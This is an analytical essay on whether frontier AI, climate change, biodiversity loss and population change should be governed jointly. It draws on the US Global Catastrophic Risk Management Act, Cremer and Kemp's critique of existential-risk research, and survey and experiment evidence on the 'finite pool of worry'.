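Officials can describe several risks in one report, as RAND did, without managing them together. Joint management takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions than separate teams would make.

### Shared capacity and side effects

The same people and institutions respond to very different disasters. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, write that the outcomes of many, perhaps all, risks depend on how well groups such as governments and scientific communities work. For example, a hospital that practises working on paper is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty AI system or a storm that cuts the power. In capability-based planning, officials list what responders must be able to do in many different emergencies, such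 as restoring communications, instead of writing a separate plan for each. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies this approach to AI.

Some measures also reduce two risks directly. Restoring a drained peat bog keeps carbon in the ground and brings back habitat for wildlife.

Joint treatment could also prevent policies that cut one risk by raising another. In 2001 Britain began taxing new cars by their carbon dioxide emissions, which favoured diesel. Diesel's share of new car sales rose from less than a fifth to about half in just over a decade, and the exhaust made city air worse. A single office responsible for both climate and health might have noticed the problem sooner, but it might also have made the same mistake, because officials already knew that diesel engines were dirtier and expected tighter standards to fix this.

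AXA's *In the face of global fragmentation, insurers are pillars of resilience* reports that 77% of the experts it surveyed in 2025 wanted global solutions, and criticizes governments for preferring to respond to one risk at a time. But a global solution can address a single risk, as the ozone treaty did, so these experts did not necessarily want the risks treated together. AXA, a French insurer, has a commercial interest in the subject.

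### The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The clearest example of joint treatment in law is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. As codified, the Act names the six kinds of threat that RAND assessed under it, but refers to emerging technologies in general, not just AI. It puts the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of assessing these threats, and requires them to work with officials from at least 16 parts of the government, including the Treasury and NASA.

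The Act requires a report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. Each report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years and, where feasible, the likelihood and consequences of the most worrying threats. It must also forecast whether risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years.

The Act also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are barely functioning, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise. The planning assumptions may be the most useful part of the Act, because a plan for a single disaster usually counts on help from places that escaped it.

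The Act is less suited to slow risks. It mentions climate change only in its sudden form and, like RAND's assessment, leaves out biodiversity loss and population change. Reporting every ten years also makes more sense for asteroids than for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three weeks before the Act became law, and the second report isn't due until 2033. The Act gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports, so officials could meet every deadline without making anyone safer.

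RAND's assessment came out after the December 2023 deadline for the first report. FEMA's future then became uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) notes that President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form on the fourth day of his second term. According to another Congressional Research Service report, a review council later recommended changes phased in over two to three years, and several bills would fundamentally revise FEMA's powers to provide disaster relief. The administration also largely dismantled the Agency for International Development, one of the bodies that must by law take part. When one agency leads the work on every risk, upheaval at that agency can disrupt all of the work at once.

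Other proposals, including ASRA's, are broader but have less legal force. In 2021 Guterres proposed an emergency platform, a set of procedures to bring governments, companies and UN agencies together during any large global shock. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, member states asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within its existing powers, but did not create the platform. Britain's approach is more modest. Its 2023 National Risk Register described both climate change and AI as chronic risks, but separate departments make policy on each.

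### A few AI companies and billions of households

The main argument against joint governance is that the risks need different kinds of policy.

| Risk | Who makes the main decisions | How soon policy can work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A few companies that train the most capable models, and many that use them | Weeks or months for a halt to training or release | Tests, incidents and forecasts, but no past catastrophe |
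| Climate change | Billions of energy users, and far fewer fuel producers | Years for emissions, decades for temperature | Long records and physical models |
| Biodiversity loss | Farmers, fishing fleets, landowners and their customers | Years to centuries, depending on the species and habitat | Surveys of a small and uneven sample of species |
| Population change | The parents of about 130 million babies a year | Decades for the size of the workforce | Censuses and birth records |

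A regulator could inspect ten AI developers one at a time, but not every household's energy use. A government that tried to inspect decisions about having children would be abusing its power. Governments therefore influence emissions mainly through prices and infrastructure, and births through policies on matters such as childcare and housing.

Another difference is that climate policy can work with partial compliance, while some AI rules need almost everyone to obey them. If one household in ten ignores a carbon tax, the tax cuts emissions by roughly a tenth less, but a single AI developer who ignores a rule against releasing dangerous models could cause the whole catastrophe.

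This contrast is weaker for fossil fuels, because only 78 producers account for most cumulative emissions. A government could regulate those companies directly, much as it might regulate AI developers. But billions of people would still need other ways to heat their homes and get to work, and nobody depends as heavily on untested frontier models.

Broad agendas can also leave nobody responsible. Voters know whom to blame if a minister for AI safety fails to require testing, but when a committee of 16 agencies fails to reduce "systemic risk", each agency can blame the others. A committee that must agree before acting also tends to act only as fast as its slowest member, which is a particular problem when AI capabilities change within months.

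These objections apply more strongly to joint decisions than to joint analysis. Analysts can study how drought affects the power supply for data centres without taking over drought policy or AI policy. They can then give the results to the officials with the authority to act on them.

### Cremer and Kemp on how researchers choose risks

Joint treatment also requires someone to decide which risks to include. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that existential risk researchers choose badly. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they find in most of the field's best-known books. It combines the beliefs that people should explore life beyond human biology, that morality means creating as much well-being as possible, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else.

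These values can affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's early definition, a fair and sustainable world that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

The same values can also distort priorities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10²⁰ people (a hundred billion billion) will live in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth a million lives on average, more than many vaccination campaigns save. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a guess about the far future could outweigh reliable evidence about people alive today.

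Cremer and Kemp also object to asking whether a single hazard could kill everyone. They think this makes AI seem a greater risk than climate change, because researchers can imagine how AI might cause extinction and can't yet rule it out, while climate research has to fit much more data. They would instead ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are, which is an argument for studying the risks together.

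On policy, Cremer and Kemp warn of response risk, the danger that an attempt to reduce one risk does harm of its own. For example, the threat of sudden nuclear war helped to justify letting the US President order a launch alone. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had higher death tolls, even after the researchers controlled for the disasters' severity and size. The study can't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since governments may take more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways the controls miss. Still, an agency responsible for every threat to humanity would have an unusually strong excuse for demanding such powers.

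As remedies, *Democratising Risk* suggests separating the science of catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are desirable, and letting ordinary citizens deliberate and vote on proposed policies. It also calls for a wider range of people in the field, where much of the money comes from a few rich donors. By the paper's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021. In a post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that the two authors had lost collaborators and mentors in disputes over it, and that one disagreement was over whether funders might refuse to support them.

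Parts of this critique have good replies. Concern about AI doesn't depend on techno-utopian values, because a 5% chance of killing everyone would mean about 410 million deaths on average, without counting future people. A danger with good evidence isn't necessarily larger than one that is harder to study. If funders had to follow majority opinion, they might miss dangers that few people had heard of. Cremer and Kemp's proposal partly avoids this problem, because researchers would still propose the policies for citizens to judge.

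Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field rarely discusses stopping dangerous technology is less accurate now than when they posted their first version in December 2021. In March 2023, researchers and technology executives called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI models. A few weeks later, 64% of experts and 70% of the public in an AXA survey said AI research should be interrupted, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026).

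### Whether one risk crowds out another

If public attention is limited, grouping AI with climate change might help one at the other's expense. Critics have made a similar claim about the different dangers of AI. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Participants then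 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The last column shows whether each effect was statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
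| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but close |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

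Only the second experiment's result on impact suggests distraction, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. The 95% confidence interval for the third experiment's result, roughly calculated from the published P value, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large distraction effect in that group is unlikely. Participants in every group of that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

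The experiments can't show how months of news coverage would affect people, because participants saw only a few headlines. They also compare AI's existential risks with its immediate harms, not AI with climate change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and institutional agendas. For example, a minister who worries equally about two dangers may still have time for only one bill.

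Under the more general "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, concern about one threat falls as concern about others rises. Studies after the 2008 recession found that economic worries had displaced some concern about the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) used COVID-19 as a harder test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, they surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. How serious respondents considered climate change did not shift significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for them and their families, ratings fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

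Attention fell much more than concern did. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* also reports that climate change became less prominent during the pandemic. People apparently talked less about climate change without thinking it had become less serious. However, climate protests and Australia's wildfires took place between the two British surveys and may have offset some of the effect of COVID-19.

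According to the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, other evidence is mixed. It cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the opposite possibility, that worry about one danger spreads to others. If that happens, a joint campaign could increase concern about both AI and climate change. Neither effect is certain enough to justify combining AI and climate policy or keeping them separate.

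AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether AI is displacing climate change as a concern. Among 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions, AI and big data rose from fourth the previous year to first, with climate change second. Among 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries, AI rose from seventh to second, but climate change stayed first.

Climate change can fall in rank even if experts care about it as much as before. If 60 of 100 experts chose climate change in both years, while the number choosing AI rose from 45 to 65, climate change would drop to second place with the same support. L'ADN reports that Brice Teinturier of Ipsos, the polling company that ran the survey, made the same point about rank. Each respondent could choose only five of 20 risks, so choosing one left fewer choices for the others, whether or not people's worry is limited.

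The experts are also a narrow group, since 89% of them work at AXA. In 2025, 82% did, and the list had 25 risks, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025). AXA changed both the panel and the list in 2026, so the two rankings are hard to compare. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) notes that respondents answered in May and June, before that summer's fires and droughts. Biodiversity fell to tenth place among experts, its lowest ever, and demographic risks came 14th. Like the UN's surveys, these rankings are a poor guide to slow risks.

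### A test for combining policies

A practical rule is to combine two risks in one policy process only when a demonstrated link between them would change the chosen action. Suppose one AI policy prevents 10 units of harm and another prevents 8 (these numbers are invented and ignore the problem of finding a common unit). If the first policy also causes 1 unit of climate damage, it is still better, so a joint process would not change the decision. If it causes 3 units, the second policy is better.

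Evidence for a link between risks can come from theory as well as from past disasters, so a link can sometimes be demonstrated before it is too late to act. For example, physics is enough to show that suddenly stopping the spraying of reflective particles would be dangerous, although nobody has sprayed them on a large scale. Where a link is still conjecture, officials can share information and pay for research before they merge any decisions.

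Considering AI growth and climate change together can improve decisions about data-centre energy. A team concerned only with AI growth might approve an onsite gas plant because it would be ready sooner than a grid connection. If a one-gigawatt plant runs 80% of the time and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 2.8 million tonnes a year, or 56 million over 20 years. A joint permit could let the plant open but require it to close once the grid connection is ready. If that took three years, the plant would emit about 8.4 million tonnes in total. Officials could issue this permit without deciding how to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

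**Emergency preparedness** also passes, at least for disaster response. If floods, cyberattacks and AI failures could overlap, a city can't assume that its neighbours will send help, so it needs larger local stores of water and fuel. An ageing city also needs more transport and medical care for people who can't leave on their own. About half of the people who died in Louisiana in Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were 75 or older. Prevention should mostly stay with specialists, since better flood defences won't stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer network.

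**Frontier AI safety rules** would mostly stay the same if regulators also considered the slow risks. Regulators decide which dangerous abilities to test for, how to protect models from theft and when to block a release. None of these decisions would change if the world were heading for 3°C of warming instead of 2°C. The EU's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy use, but climate officials can use that information without helping to write the safety tests.

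These rules do need to be combined with policy on some faster risks. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, regulators may need to work with the companies that sell synthetic DNA. If a model can attack a power grid, the grid's operators need to know before the model is released. Ageing matters more for rules on how hospitals and care homes use AI. A rule that a nurse must check every AI decision does little good if the hospital can't hire enough nurses. Health officials would therefore need to plan staffing and AI supervision together.
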